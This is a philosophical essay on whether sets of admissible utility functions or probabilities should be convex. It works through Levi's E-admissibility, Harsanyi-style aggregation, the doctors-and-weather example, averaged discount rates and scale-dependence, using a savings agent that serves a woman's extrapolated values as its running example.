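With two functions, a picture gives most of the proof. Plot each lottery as a point, with its expected utility under *u* on the horizontal axis and under *v* on the vertical. The family is at (1, 0), global health at (0, 1) and the school at (*c*, *c*), and the lotteries fill the triangle between them. Let *m* be any utility function that preserves the shared comparisons. If two lotteries occupy the same point, *u* and *v* are both indifferent between them, so *m* must be too. The value of *m* therefore depends only on the point. And since the expected utility of a lottery is the weighted average of the utilities of its prizes, *m* must change at a constant rate across the triangle, which means that

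*m = a·u + b·v + k*.

Now move to the right without moving up or down. That is a gain under *u* and no loss under *v*, so *m* cannot fall, and *a* cannot be negative. The same argument with an upward move covers *b*. They cannot both be zero, because *m* would then be constant and would ignore the strict preferences that *u* and *v* share. Dividing by *a + b* changes only the unit and makes the weights sum to one, and *k* only shifts the zero. So *m* is a mixture of *u* and *v*. (When *c* is exactly 0.5 the triangle flattens into a line, and the step about signs needs a longer argument.)

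The signs of the weights matter in this example. Take a function that gives the school 1 and the other two options 0. When *c* is 0.6, it equals 5*u* + 5*v* − 5, which is the half-and-half average on a different scale. When *c* is 0.4, it equals 5 − 5*u* − 5*v*, so its weights are negative and it contradicts the shared preference for the coin toss. The condition about indifference alone would still allow this function, because no two lotteries occupy the same point unless *c* is 0.5, so there are no shared indifferences to violate.

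Strengthening the condition too far would cause the opposite problem by excluding *u* itself. Suzuki, in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem*, states a version with *Strong Pareto*, under which the observer must prefer one lottery to another if some individual does and none objects. All the weights then have to be positive, but *u* gives *v* no weight. Levi needs a condition between the two that preserves preferences shared by everybody but allows a function to stay the same when only *v* increases.

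*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends Harsanyi's theorem to individuals who are themselves undecided, each represented by a set of utility functions. Society's preferences then correspond to a set of aggregation rules that are utilitarian in a generalized sense. This extension is useful here because an extrapolated version of the woman might still be undecided about some things. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the original theorem to an AI that serves all of humanity, and concludes that the AI would maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The post first fixes one utility function for each person, because doubling a function leaves that person's preferences unchanged but changes the sum.

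These theorems show that every permissible function is a mixture. To show that the set must be convex, Levi also needs the converse, that every mixture is permissible. The theorems do not prove this, because a set containing only *u* and *v* preserves their shared comparisons just as well as the convex hull does. His summary of the Dick and Jane case moves quickly from one claim to the other. In the paper on George and Tony, he is more explicit and assumes that any function that could be permissible is permissible.

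An admissible extrapolation is by definition one that the standard of idealization does not rule out, so the assumption is harmless only if the standard requires nothing more than preserving the shared comparisons. A standard might also require that the woman could arrive at the function by learning and reflecting. Then *u* and *v* could be admissible while their average is not, because no amount of learning and reflection would lead her to it.

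### Compromises near the top and near the bottom

Levi's other argument is that an agent whose set contains only *u* and *v* would have to reject even very good compromises. Suppose the school scores 0.99 under both functions. It is not E-admissible, because neither function ranks it first, so the agent must endow the family or fund global health. Compared with choosing the school, either option gains 0.01 under one function and loses 0.99 under the other, which is hard to accept. If the school instead scores 0.01 under both, rejecting it seems right. Levi thinks a conflicted person should be free to choose the first compromise but should avoid the second.

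If the agent cannot toss a coin, E-admissibility passes both parts of this test when the set includes all the mixtures. Without the mixtures, it rejects the school even at 0.99, while maximality, maximin and minimax regret keep the school even at 0.01.

Levi had given a version with money in 1999. One gamble wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. A second gamble reverses the payoffs, and the third option is to refuse both. The decision maker has no settled view of the hypothesis, and every probability from 0 to 1 is permissible. On a scale where the worst payoff is 0 and the best is 1, refusing scores 0.45 whether the hypothesis is true or false. E-admissibility rules out refusing for the same reason it rules out not betting in Bradley's coin example. If the gambles instead win $45 and lose $55, refusing scores 0.55. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is as likely as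 not then expects to lose $5 on either gamble and does best to refuse.

In the paper on George and Tony, Levi turns this contrast into a criterion. He writes that if the set is convex, being second worst is "necessary and sufficient" for an intermediate option to fail E-admissibility. An option is second worst when both parties score it below 0.5. Levi calls this a "very attractive condition" and counts it as strong support for convexity.

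The exact condition is slightly different. Suppose the compromise scores *x* under *u* and *y* under *v*. As in the savings example, the family scores 1 under *u* and 0 under *v*, and global health scores 0 under *u* and 1 under *v*. A mixture with weight *w* on *u* then gives the family a score of *w*, global health 1 − *w*, and the compromise *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*.

Suppose first that *x + y* is at least 1. With even weights, the rivals each get 0.5 and the compromise gets (*x + y*)/2, which is at least 0.5, so the compromise is best or tied for best.

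Now suppose that *x + y* is less than 1, so that 1 − *x* is greater than *y* and 1 − *y* is greater than *x*. If *w* is at least 0.5, the family's lead over the compromise is

*w*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *w*)*y*,

which is positive, because *w* is at least as large as 1 − *w* and 1 − *x* is larger than *y*. If *w* is at most 0.5, the same reasoning shows that global health is ahead. So the compromise is best under some mixture exactly when

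*x + y ≥ 1*.

Consider a compromise with *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.3. It scores above 0.5 under *u*, so it is not second worst in Levi's sense, and by his criterion it should be E-admissible once the set includes every mixture. But its scores add up to only 0.9, so no mixture ranks it first. It comes closest with even weights, where it gets 0.45 and each rival gets 0.5.

Being second worst by both is therefore sufficient for exclusion but not necessary. Levi's criterion is right whenever the two scores fall on the same side of 0.5, which includes every case where *x* and *y* are equal, like the savings example and his gambles. It can go wrong when they fall on opposite sides. Calling a compromise second worst when its *average* score is below 0.5 fixes this.

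The repaired criterion is a little less intuitive because it lets a high score under one function make up for a low score under the other. For instance, a compromise with *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.2 passes, although it is near the bottom under *v*. That seems acceptable, because the family is even lower under *v*, and E-admissibility permits the agent to choose the family. The argument for convexity still holds, since it relies mainly on cases like 0.99 and 0.01, where the old and new criteria agree.

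This argument still applies only to those who already accept E-admissibility. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish do, but by Levi's account they hold that a compromise near the top is only sometimes an acceptable choice. For them, whether it is acceptable depends on which functions are in the set, and they don't think the set should be chosen to fit a judgment about the compromise.

### Lotteries that beat the compromise

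Comparing the compromise with a lottery shows why 0.6 and 0.3 are not good enough, without mentioning mixtures. A lottery that picks the family with probability *p*, and global health otherwise, has an expected utility of *p* under *u* and 1 − *p* under *v*. It beats a compromise worth *x* under *u* and *y* under *v* on both functions if *p* is greater than *x* and less than 1 − *y*. Such a *p* exists exactly when *x + y* is less than 1. For the compromise at 0.6 and 0.3, any *p* between 0.6 and 0.7 works. With *p* at 0.65, the lottery is worth 0.65 under *u* and 0.35 under *v*.

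The equivalence holds for any finite number of options and functions. An option is best under no mixture exactly when some lottery over the other options beats it under all the original functions. Pearce's theorem is the same fact stated for probabilities.

One direction is easy. If a lottery beats the option under both *u* and *v*, it also beats the option under every mixture of them. For each mixture, at least one of the lottery's prizes must then beat the option under that mixture, since a lottery is never worth more than its best prize.

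The other direction uses the picture from Harsanyi's theorem. The lotteries over the other options fill a convex region, and the points that beat the compromise under both functions form a quadrant above it and to its right. If no lottery lies in that quadrant, a straight line through the compromise separates the region from the quadrant. The line cannot slope upward, because it would then cut into the quadrant. Its slope gives two nonnegative weights, and under the mixture with those weights, no lottery over the other options is worth more than the compromise.

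In the savings example, the coin toss at (0.5, 0.5) beats the school on both *u* and *v* when *c* is 0.4, but no lottery does when *c* is 0.6. If the set contains only *u* and *v*, E-admissibility rejects the school in both cases. Once the mixtures are admitted, it rejects exactly the options that some lottery beats, apart from ties.

Levi would not defend his view by assuming that the agent can always choose a lottery. Walley had thought it reasonable to assume that decision makers can always randomize among their options. Levi replied that such cases are the exception, and that if Walley were right, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. In Levi's theory, a person's permissible functions are first defined over all the lotteries, including those she cannot choose, and she then applies them to the options she has. When *c* is 0.4, Levi rejects the school because no permissible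 function ranks it first. A coin toss that the agent cannot perform only helps to show this.

*A fungibility theorem*, a post on LessWrong, draws a more demanding conclusion from the same mathematics. It considers a person with many values who chooses a policy for the rest of her life. She can pick a policy at random, so lotteries between policies are also policies. The theorem states that if no other policy would serve one of her values better without serving another worse, then her policy maximizes some weighted sum of the values, with nonnegative weights. According to the post, the proof is basically that of the complete class theorem, a result in statistics that goes back to Abraham Wald. The post concludes that she has reason to pick one such sum and maximize it, whereas Levi lets her use any function in the set without requiring her to settle on one.

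A commenter on the post objects that a person could choose well from every menu and still need different weights for different menus. Levi's rule permits this, but it is risky. Suppose the savings agent must make two decisions. The first offers a gain of 1 under *u* or 2 under *v*, and the second offers a gain of 2 under *u* or 1 under *v*. If the agent takes the gain under *u* first and the gain under *v* second, each choice is permissible, but it gains only 1 under each function, when the opposite choices would have gained it 2 under each. This is a reason to choose one policy for both decisions together, as the post recommends, but not to leave out the mixtures, because an agent with only *u* and *v* in its set could make the same mistake.

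### Minimal rationality

When people dispute the standards of rationality, Levi recommends adopting weak ones, because it is hard to argue for strong ones without assuming what is in dispute. But he denies that dropping convexity weakens the standard, even though convexity looks like an extra demand on a person's state of mind. Convexity forbids her to rule out certain functions, so in his view it requires her to keep an open mind, which would otherwise be optional.

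Whether convexity is the weaker standard depends on how one measures weakness. Levi counts the functions that a person rules out. One could instead count the states of mind that the standard allows. With convexity, someone who takes *u* and *v* seriously must accept their whole convex hull. Without it, she may accept the hull or just the two functions. Dropping convexity therefore gives the weaker standard on the second measure, and Levi offers no separate reason to prefer the first. On his own measure, a set containing every utility function would be weaker still, since it rules out nothing. He stops at the mixtures because of the Paretian condition, which is itself a standard of rationality.

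Levi does not follow the principle everywhere either. Maximality rejects fewer options than E-admissibility, so a preference for weak standards should favour it. Levi answers that weakening standards can amount to abandoning them. He may be right about maximality, which would let the agent found the school at *c* = 0.01. But his answer is a judgment about which restrictions are worth having, and someone who rejects convexity can make the same kind of judgment.

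Whether the appeal begs the question depends on whom Levi is addressing. Someone may have *u* and *v* in her set only because she has thought of no other functions. She has no grounds for excluding the compromises, and Levi's advice to leave them open is reasonable. Another person may be sure that either her family or strangers abroad should take precedence, unsure which, and convinced that giving them equal weight would be a mistake. She has considered the half-and-half average and ruled it out. Jones's duty to repay was a comparison between options, but this person is committed to one function or the other and nothing in between. Under a convexity requirement, no rational person can have a commitment of that form. Levi's opponents deny this, and some of their counterexamples involve such commitments. Levi concedes that the disagreement is very hard to settle without begging critical issues.

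The argument from compromises gives an agent that uses E-admissibility a better reason to include the mixtures when it does not know whether the woman has ruled them out. If *c* is 0.6, an agent that wrongly includes the mixtures will at worst found a school worth 0.6 under both functions, while one that wrongly leaves them out has to choose an option worth nothing under one of the functions.

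## The case against admitting every mixture

Levi's main opponents accept E-admissibility, his rule for choosing options, but reject his requirement that the set be convex. Their argument concerns credal sets (sets of probability functions), whose members can be averaged without first choosing a unit. It is easiest to follow in that setting, and much of it also applies to values.

### Menus that reveal a missing average

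For years, a common defence of convexity was that pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish a set from its convex hull, so a person may as well use the hull, which commits her to less. Cozman, in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, reports almost unanimous agreement that nothing in a person's behaviour could justify a smaller set.

Seidenfeld and colleagues refuted this defence by constructing menus that test whether a credal set contains a given function. For any two different sets, convex or not, at least one function belongs to only one of them, and under E-admissibility the two sets lead to different choices from the menu for that function.

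The earlier example of such a menu was for two equally likely states, but the method also works when the chances are unequal. For a probability function that gives rain a chance of 1/4, the menu has three options: 1/4 whatever the weather, 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and 1/3 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. Under that function, all three have an expected utility of 1/4 and tie for best. The bet on rain has a higher expected utility than 1/4 if a function gives rain a higher chance, and the bet on dry weather does if the function gives rain a lower chance. So the sure 1/4 is E-admissible only if the set contains that exact function. With more than two states, the menu needs one bet for each.

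The idea also applies to utility functions if the menu can include lotteries. Seidenfeld (2015), in *Three degrees of Imprecise Probability [IP] Theory*, uses a menu of two rival options and a fair coin toss between them. In the savings example, the menu would be the family, global health and a toss between the two. With *u* and *v* alone, the toss is not E-admissible, because each function ranks one of the prizes above the toss. Under their half-and-half average, all three options are worth 0.5, so adding that average to the set makes the toss E-admissible, whatever the value of the school.

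This is a little awkward for Levi's opponents. An agent with only *u* and *v* in its set may endow the family or fund global health, but it may not commit itself to choosing between them by a coin toss, even though choosing on a whim is hardly better. The opponents can reply that the agent may still toss a coin privately and act on the result, since either option is E-admissible once the coin has landed.

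The result shows that convexity affects what people do, but it gives no reason to prefer one set to another. The opponents still need a case in which a person has good grounds for excluding the averages.

### Two doctors and the weather

In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, a patient may be allergic to something. Treatment 1 is worth 1 if he is not allergic and 0 if he is, and treatment 2 is the reverse. A third plan is to give treatment 1 if the day is cloudy and treatment 2 if it is sunny, but checking the weather lowers the plan's value by 0.01.

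Two medical experts advise on the case. The first puts the chance of an allergy at 0.4 and the chance of sun at 0.2. The second puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both think the allergy and the weather are independent, so the first expert's probability for "allergic and sunny" is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the second's is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

The weather plan succeeds if the patient is allergic and it is sunny, or if he is not allergic and it is cloudy. The first expert puts the probability of this at 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56, and the second puts it at 0.48 + 0.08, which is the same. Subtracting the fee leaves 0.55.

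| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Weather plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Second expert | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Even average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would choose the weather plan, but it is best under every average that gives the first expert a weight strictly between 0.25 and 0.75, including the even average. Under the averages, the weather is relevant to whether the patient is allergic. For example, the even average gives a 50% chance of allergy, but a 56% chance given that it is sunny. A convex credal set therefore allows the person in charge to give something up in order to base the treatment on the weather, which both experts regard as a waste.

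But we cannot settle the matter from the numbers alone. If we subtract 0.4 from every figure in the experts' rows and multiply by five, we get 1, 0 and 0.75 for one expert and 0, 1 and 0.75 for the other, which is the savings table with *c* set to 0.75. Levi would call such an option a good compromise, and he thought that a rule which forbids good compromises must be wrong. Also, no lottery between the two treatments beats the weather plan for both experts, because the lottery's two expected utilities always sum to 1 and the plan's sum to 1.1.

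The plan looks silly because of where its 0.55 comes from. Each expert thinks the weather merely randomizes between the treatments, for a fee. The first would prefer a free lottery with an 80% chance of treatment 1, and the second would prefer one with a 20% chance. Both object to paying for randomization, but they would not accept the same lottery in the plan's place.

The plan can also look sensible if you assume that one of the experts is right about everything and you don't know which. A sunny day is then evidence for the second expert, who expected sun, and so for her view that the patient is probably allergic. If you give the two experts even odds, this reasoning gives exactly the 56% above, and the information is well worth 0.01.

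Levi cannot defend the plan this way, because on his account neither function is correct, and a person in suspense between them does not assign odds to which one is. So the example counts most against convexity in the cases of indeterminacy for which he wanted it.

### What Levi could say about the weather

According to Cozman, Levi already knew in 1980 that convexity clashes with independence. Levi used a different notion of irrelevance, which concerns the whole set. In this sense, the weather is irrelevant to the allergy if learning the weather leaves the set of probabilities for the allergy unchanged. The experts' convex hull meets this condition, because the probability of an allergy ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 before anyone learns the weather, and the range stays the same whether the day is sunny or cloudy.

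This seems right as an account of what a person learns from the weather. The problem remains, because E-admissibility is checked one function at a time. The weather plan only has to be best under one function, and it is best under the even average because that average has its own correlation between sun and allergy.

Seidenfeld and colleagues mention another reply, which depends on the order of the choices. Suppose the person in charge can choose a treatment now, or pay 0.01 to see the weather and choose afterwards. If she pays and sees that it is sunny, the probability of an allergy still ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so both treatments are still E-admissible. The plan requires her to choose treatment 2 at that point, but she is as undecided as before and cannot count on doing so. Seidenfeld and colleagues hold that paying is not E-admissible in this version, whether or not the set is convex,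 and they believe that Levi would agree.

In the original version, she has to commit herself at once, perhaps by leaving written instructions for a nurse, and convexity still permits the weather plan. Both sides accept that when probabilities are unsettled, which options are acceptable can depend on whether someone commits to a plan or chooses step by step, so the difference between the two versions does not refute Levi. But it is hard to see why a wasteful plan should become acceptable because a nurse carries it out.

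### Betting on an average

Kyburg and Pittarelli argued against convexity in 1992. In one of their examples, an option is best under neither of two probability functions but beats both rivals under their even average, by 3.25 to 3.125. The convex hull therefore leaves three options open where the two functions leave only two, which they call "unnecessary indecisiveness". Cozman is amused that they used Levi's proposal of E-admissibility to argue against convexity, which Levi also proposed. Their sequel, *Set-based bayesianism* (1996), keeps E-admissibility but drops convexity.

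Their other argument, in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, concerns money. You know that a coin's tosses are independent and that its chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. If the chance is 0.1, the probability of two heads in a row is 0.01, and if it is 0.5, the probability is 0.25. Averaging the two cases equally gives a probability of 0.13 for two heads and 0.17 for heads then tails. Levi would allow you to bet according to these averaged probabilities.

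An opponent sells you a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads. He also buys a ticket from you for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads and then tails. Both prices are fair according to the average. But if the coin's true chance of heads is *p*, his expected gain in dollars is

*−250p² + 150p − 12.5*.

This is zero when *p* is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive in between, with a peak of $10 at 0.3. If you keep accepting these bets, you are almost certain to lose money in the long run unless the true chance is exactly 0.1 or 0.5.

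This loss does not measure the harm done by averaging, because an agent that respects independence can lose in the same way. Suppose you bet as though the chance of heads were exactly 0.3. Your opponent buys a ticket from you for $9 that pays $100 on two heads, and sells you one for $18 that pays $60 if the first toss lands heads. Both prices are fair at 0.3. If the true chance of heads is *p*, his expected gain is *100(p − 0.3)²*, which is positive unless *p* is 0.3. Betting repeatedly on one guess about the coin is risky even when the guess is not an average.

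A simpler objection remains, that the average misdescribes the coin. Under the average, a first head raises the chance of a second from 0.30 to about 0.43, but if a coin's tosses are independent, the first doesn't affect the chance of heads on the second. Someone who thinks the two chances are equally likely should raise her probability this way, because a first head is evidence for the higher chance. But then the average only summarizes her uncertainty, as with the urn of coloured balls.

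### Knowledge with an "or" in it

Kyburg and Pittarelli also describe a die whose maker has favoured the 1 at the expense of the 2, or the reverse. The favoured number has a chance of 3/12 and the other has 1/12. Averaging the two possibilities gives each number a chance of 1/6, as on a fair die, even though you know this die is biased.

Van Camp, de Cooman and colleagues give a simpler example in *Modelling Indifference with Choice Functions*, a coin whose sides are either both heads or both tails. They point out that models built on pairwise comparisons cannot express an "or" belief like this one, but models built on choices among three or more options can.

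A woman who has ruled out giving her family and strangers abroad equal weight has values of the same form, and an agent could learn this from what she rejects. In *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) take a list of options that a person rejects from particular menus and work out the largest credal set that would explain the rejections. They let this set have gaps instead of requiring it to be convex, and they count this as a strength of their approach.

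For the savings, the method gives a set between Levi's answer and the bare pair of functions. Suppose that *c* is 0.6 and the woman once said that she would reject the school if all three uses were available. Her remark excludes only the mixtures that put the school first or tied for first, which are those with a weight on *u* from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent keeps *u*, *v* and all the other mixtures. It has followed Levi's advice to rule out as little as possible, but its set is still not convex, because her remark was about a choice among three options.

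### Averaging two discount rates

Independence is a property of probabilities, so we need a property of utility functions to test whether mixing can do similar damage to values. Consistency over time will work, but unanimous preferences won't, since every mixture preserves them.

Suppose that two extrapolations of one person differ only in how they discount the future. Under the patient one, each year's delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.9, and under the impatient one by 0.5. Measure both so that a benefit today has the same value under each. Their even mixture then gives a benefit *t* years away a value of

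*(0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ)/2*

times its value today.

Over the first year, the equal mixture of 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ falls from 1 to 0.70, a yearly factor of 0.70. Between the tenth year and the eleventh, it falls from about 0.175 to 0.157, a yearly factor of 0.90. The factor rises because the impatient function, 0.5ᵗ, soon contributes almost nothing. After ten years it is about 0.001, while 0.9ᵗ is 0.35.

Suppose a trustee can award 10 scholarships this year or 12 next year. Waiting is always better under the patient function, because 12 × 0.9 is 10.8, and always worse under the impatient one, because 12 × 0.5 is 6. A trustee who uses the mixture will award 10 this year, since 12 × 0.7 is 8.4, but will plan to wait if the same choice comes up in ten years. If she forms the mixture afresh when that year arrives, she will drop the plan and award 10 at once, a reversal that neither function alone would produce.

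The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv studied this problem for groups of people. Their *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) showed that adding up the utilities of people with different discount factors always produces such a bias toward the present. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) showed more generally that any method of combining the utilities must be inconsistent over time if it respects unanimous preferences and does not simply follow one person. With two extrapolations, following one person means using one of the originals, so any genuine mixture of them is inconsistent over time.

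One might try to escape by choosing a compromise with a constant factor, say 0.7 every year. That restores consistency but gives up unanimity. Consider a project that brings 48 units of benefit now, costs 140 next year and returns 100 the year after:

- With a factor of 0.9, it is worth 48 − 126 + 81 = 3.
- With a factor of 0.5, it is worth 48 − 70 + 25 = 3.
- With a factor of 0.7, it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1.

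The project is worthwhile under both extrapolations and under their mixture, but not under the compromise that discounts at a constant rate. Unless the person's representative sides with one extrapolation, she cannot both respect everything the extrapolations agree on and discount at a constant rate.

### When losing the property matters

An agent that commits all the savings today will never be tempted to revise its plan, as the trustee is. The trustee can also avoid this temptation, and keep her plan to wait, by forming the mixture once and measuring every later delay from that first year. But within ten years she will be acting almost entirely on the patient extrapolation, even though the compromise began as an even one.

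It also matters why the extrapolations have the property. Kyburg and Pittarelli distinguish two cases when discussing how to pool the opinions of several experts. If the experts' figures just happen to make two events independent, an average that loses the independence does no harm. But if the experts believe the events are independent, and used that belief to work out their other probabilities, the average discards a belief they all hold.

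Constant discounting could be of either kind. Whoever modelled the woman's values may have chosen the formula for convenience, and she may not care about it. But suppose that under every acceptable idealization she would object to making plans that she expects to abandon. A mixture that leads to such plans then conflicts with a value that all her extrapolations share.

In one example involving risk, the loss is probably harmless. Suppose the person's willingness to accept a given bet doesn't depend on her wealth under either of two extrapolations, but one is more cautious than the other. By the same arithmetic as for discounting, she becomes less cautious under the mixture as she gets richer, which many people would find more sensible than either original.

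The properties that mixing can destroy tend to contain an "if" or an "or". A simple comparison such as "the family is better than the school" holds under every mixture of *u* and *v* if it holds under both. But consider "If waiting is better in ten years, it is better now." This holds under the patient function because waiting is better both times, and under the impatient one because waiting is worse both times. A mixture of the two can violate it by making waiting better in ten years but worse now.

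### Two meanings of "admissible"

A standard of idealization might describe a process, such as ten more years of learning and argument, and admit only the functions that process could produce. There may then be no acceptable run of the process that ends in a given mixture of *u* and *v*. Another standard might admit every function that respects what the extrapolations agree on, and by Levi's Paretian argument the mixtures would then belong in the set. Some of the dispute about convexity arises because the two sides have different kinds of standard in mind.

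Philosophers who write about idealized values mostly think of them as the output of a process, and two of them give reasons to expect gaps in that output. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that a single idealized person could appreciate every life open to her. One of his examples is the life of an Amish person who does not know what else society offers. Someone who does know cannot experience that life from the inside. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that appreciating different lives may require different traits, which one person cannot combine.

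The woman with the savings might be in this position. Years spent among her relatives could lead her to *u*, and years of work abroad could lead her to *v*, with each experience making her less able to appreciate the other. No version of her would then be well placed to weigh the two, and the even mixture would not be the considered view of anyone she could become.

The best reply is that the process of reflection can include learning about its own possible results. If the woman learned that equally good reflection could have led her to *u* or to *v*, she might well settle on a compromise, and it would be hard to justify not telling her under a standard that calls for considering more arguments. This reply makes some mixtures more plausible as products of reflection, but not all of them, and convexity requires all. She might also respond to the information by firmly favoring *u* or *v*.

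Sobel's and Rosati's doubts also count against the process reading. If nobody could be fully informed, every available idealization is partial, and a gap between *u* and *v* may only reflect which partial idealizations someone happened to consider. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith raises the related worry that the many available idealization procedures may disagree, and that it is unclear what would give one of them authority over the rest. He suggests that at some point a person has to decide what to value rather than discover it. On that view, the fact that no procedure yields a compromise is weak evidence against it, since the woman could still choose it, though she could equally reject it.

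### What counts as agreement

Whether the agreement reading supports convexity depends on what we count as agreement. Levi counts comparisons between two options, including lotteries. But when *c* is 0.6, the school is also not the best of the three uses under both *u* and *v*, and the two experts agree that the weather plan is not the best of the three plans. If we count these judgments about whole menus as agreements, many mixtures violate them, and the agreement reading no longer supports convexity.

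Levi can answer that these agreements are hollow, because each side disputes the other's reason for rejecting the school. Preserving the verdict would also mean rejecting his compromise at 0.99. This is a strong answer for the savings example as it stands.

It is weaker for the doctors, who share a reason. Each rejects the plan because the weather has nothing to do with allergies, and each would still say so after seeing the other's figures. The woman who rules out evenly split compromises may have a shared reason too, if she would think under either extrapolation that dividing her loyalty evenly is a kind of betrayal. Levi himself insisted that refusing to make a determinate probability judgment can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*), and she could presumably be just as clear-headed in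 ruling out those compromises.

So it seems better to exclude a mixture only when the same reason against it holds under both extrapolations, and not merely because neither ranks its favoured options first. The savings agent can check for such a reason by asking what each version of the woman would say about the school after learning about the other version. If the version described by *u* objects only that the family matters more, her objection depends on a point the other version disputes, and the agent can leave the compromise open. If both versions would still object to half measures as such, the agent should leave out the even mixture.

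## Whether adding mixtures requires a common scale

An agent needs a common scale for *u* and *v* only if it admits some of their mixtures and excludes others. To exclude the even mixture, for example, it has to know which mixture is the even one, and that depends on the units. If it admits every mixture, it gets the same set whichever scale it uses.

### Admitting every mixture

Let *k* be any positive number and replace *v* with *k·v*. A mixture that gives *u* the weight *a* is now

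*a·u + (1 − a)k·v*.

Dividing it by *a + (1 − a)k* makes the coefficients of *u* and *v* sum to one again without changing any ranking. So the new mixture ranks everything exactly as an original mixture does, namely the one that gives *u* the weight

*a′ = a / (a + (1 − a)k)*.

As *a* increases from 0 to 1, *a′* also increases from 0 to 1, without skipping any value. The rescaled pair therefore produces the same rankings as the original pair, though at different weights. Adding a constant to *v* still doesn't change any rankings.

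Suppose *c* is 0.6. On the original scale, the school is best when the weight on *u* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If *k* is 9, it is best when the weight is between about 0.86 and 0.93. At a weight of 0.9, for example, the family and global health each score 0.9 and the school scores 1.08. This range is narrower, but the school is still E-admissible because E-admissibility only requires that some mixture rank it first.

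The argument works for any finite number of functions, each multiplied by its own positive constant. If a function with weight *aᵢ* is multiplied by *kᵢ*, its weight becomes *aᵢkᵢ* divided by the sum of all these products.

We can picture a utility function without a fixed unit as a ray from the origin. Choosing a unit picks one point on the ray. Changing the units can move the segment between the points for *u* and *v*, but the segment always crosses the same rays. Aryal works with the whole collection of rays, a *cone*, which contains every positive multiple and every sum of its members.

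Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, instead picks a point on each ray by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Extrapolations like *u* and *v* rank different outcomes worst, but Nau notes that one can always add two outcomes to the list, one better and one worse than all the rest. This loses no generality, because Nau uses the functions only to represent preferences, but it gives no reason to think that the resulting units measure how much anything matters.

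So the agent can apply a unanimity test, maximality or E-admissibility to the full convex hull without comparing a unit of *u* with a unit of *v*.

### Picking out one mixture or a range of them

When *k* is 9, equal weights correspond to original weights of 0.1 on *u* and 0.9 on *v*. If *c* is also 0.6, that changes the best option from the school to global health.

The problem remains even if we know how likely each function is. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on LessWrong, considers a person who is unsure whether to value a population by its average welfare or its total welfare. She can create either one person with a welfare of 10 or a thousand people with a welfare of 5 each, and she is 99% confident in the average theory. Weighting the two theories by her confidence gives 10 for the single person and 54.95 for the thousand. Of that 54.95, 50 comes from the total theory,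 which she thinks has a 1% chance of being right.

The post adds a theory that multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population. If she can also create ten thousand people, this theory dominates the sum even if she thinks it is extremely unlikely.

An agent that avoids choosing a single mixture but still wants each extrapolation to have a substantial influence could admit only mixtures whose weight on *u* is between 0.4 and 0.6. With *c* at 0.6, the school is best, or tied for best, under all of them. But if the agent multiplies *v* by nine and applies the same restriction, it admits the mixtures whose weight on *u* was originally about 0.07 to 0.14. Global health, not the school, is best under all of those.

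A wider range of weights would not solve this unless it included every weight strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent admits at least one such weight, a suitable choice of *k* turns it into any other. A range that gives the same rankings on every scale must therefore contain all the genuine mixtures or none. Levi's convex hull meets this condition, as does the bare pair of functions that his opponents might prefer, but an intermediate position stated as a range of weights does not.

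Such a position can still be independent of scale if the agent states it in terms of choices. By rejecting the school from the full menu, the woman excludes mixtures with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 on one scale and between about 0.86 and 0.93 on the other, but both ranges represent the same rankings. So if she objects to half measures, the agent should ask which options or trade-offs she has in mind, and not simply remove the mixture with equal weights.

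### Limits of infinite sets

A standard of idealization might admit an infinite sequence of extrapolations. An agent that wants its set to be closed must then add the functions the sequence approaches. Which functions these are can depend on the scale, even if the agent admits every mixture.

Suppose that *z* measures how many lives a policy saves, *w* measures how comfortable people are, and the admissible extrapolations are

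*w + z*, *w + 2z*, *w + 3z*, and so on.

Each puts more weight on lives than the one before. Any mixture of finitely many of them has the form *w + mz*, with *m* at least 1. On this scale the sequence approaches no function, because the coefficient of *z* grows without limit. Now divide the *n*th function by *n*, which leaves its preferences unchanged. The sequence becomes

*w/n + z*,

which approaches *z*. The limit *z* therefore belongs to the closed set on the second scale but not on the first.

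Whether the set includes *z* matters when two options tie under *z*. Suppose two policies save the same number of lives, no other policy saves more, and one of the two leaves people more comfortable. Every extrapolation in the sequence ranks the more comfortable policy higher, so without *z*, E-admissibility and maximality both reject the other. If the set includes *z*, the less comfortable policy ties for best under *z*, so both rules allow it.

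With a finite menu, adding *z* can make a new option E-admissible only if that option ties for best under *z*, because an option that is strictly best under *z* is also best under *w + nz* once *n* is large enough. With a continuous choice, an option can become E-admissible without a tie. Suppose the agent can spend any fraction *s* of a budget, with *w* = −*s* and *z* = −(1 − *s*)². The best fraction under *w + nz* is 1 − 1/(2*n*), so spending the whole budget is best only under *z*. The practical difference is small, since spending 99.9% is best when *n* is 500.

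Averages of infinitely many functions raise a similar problem. If the agent gives weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the extrapolations with *n* equal to 2, 4, 8 and so on, the coefficient of *z* in the average is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If the agent first divides each function by its *n*, the average is finite.

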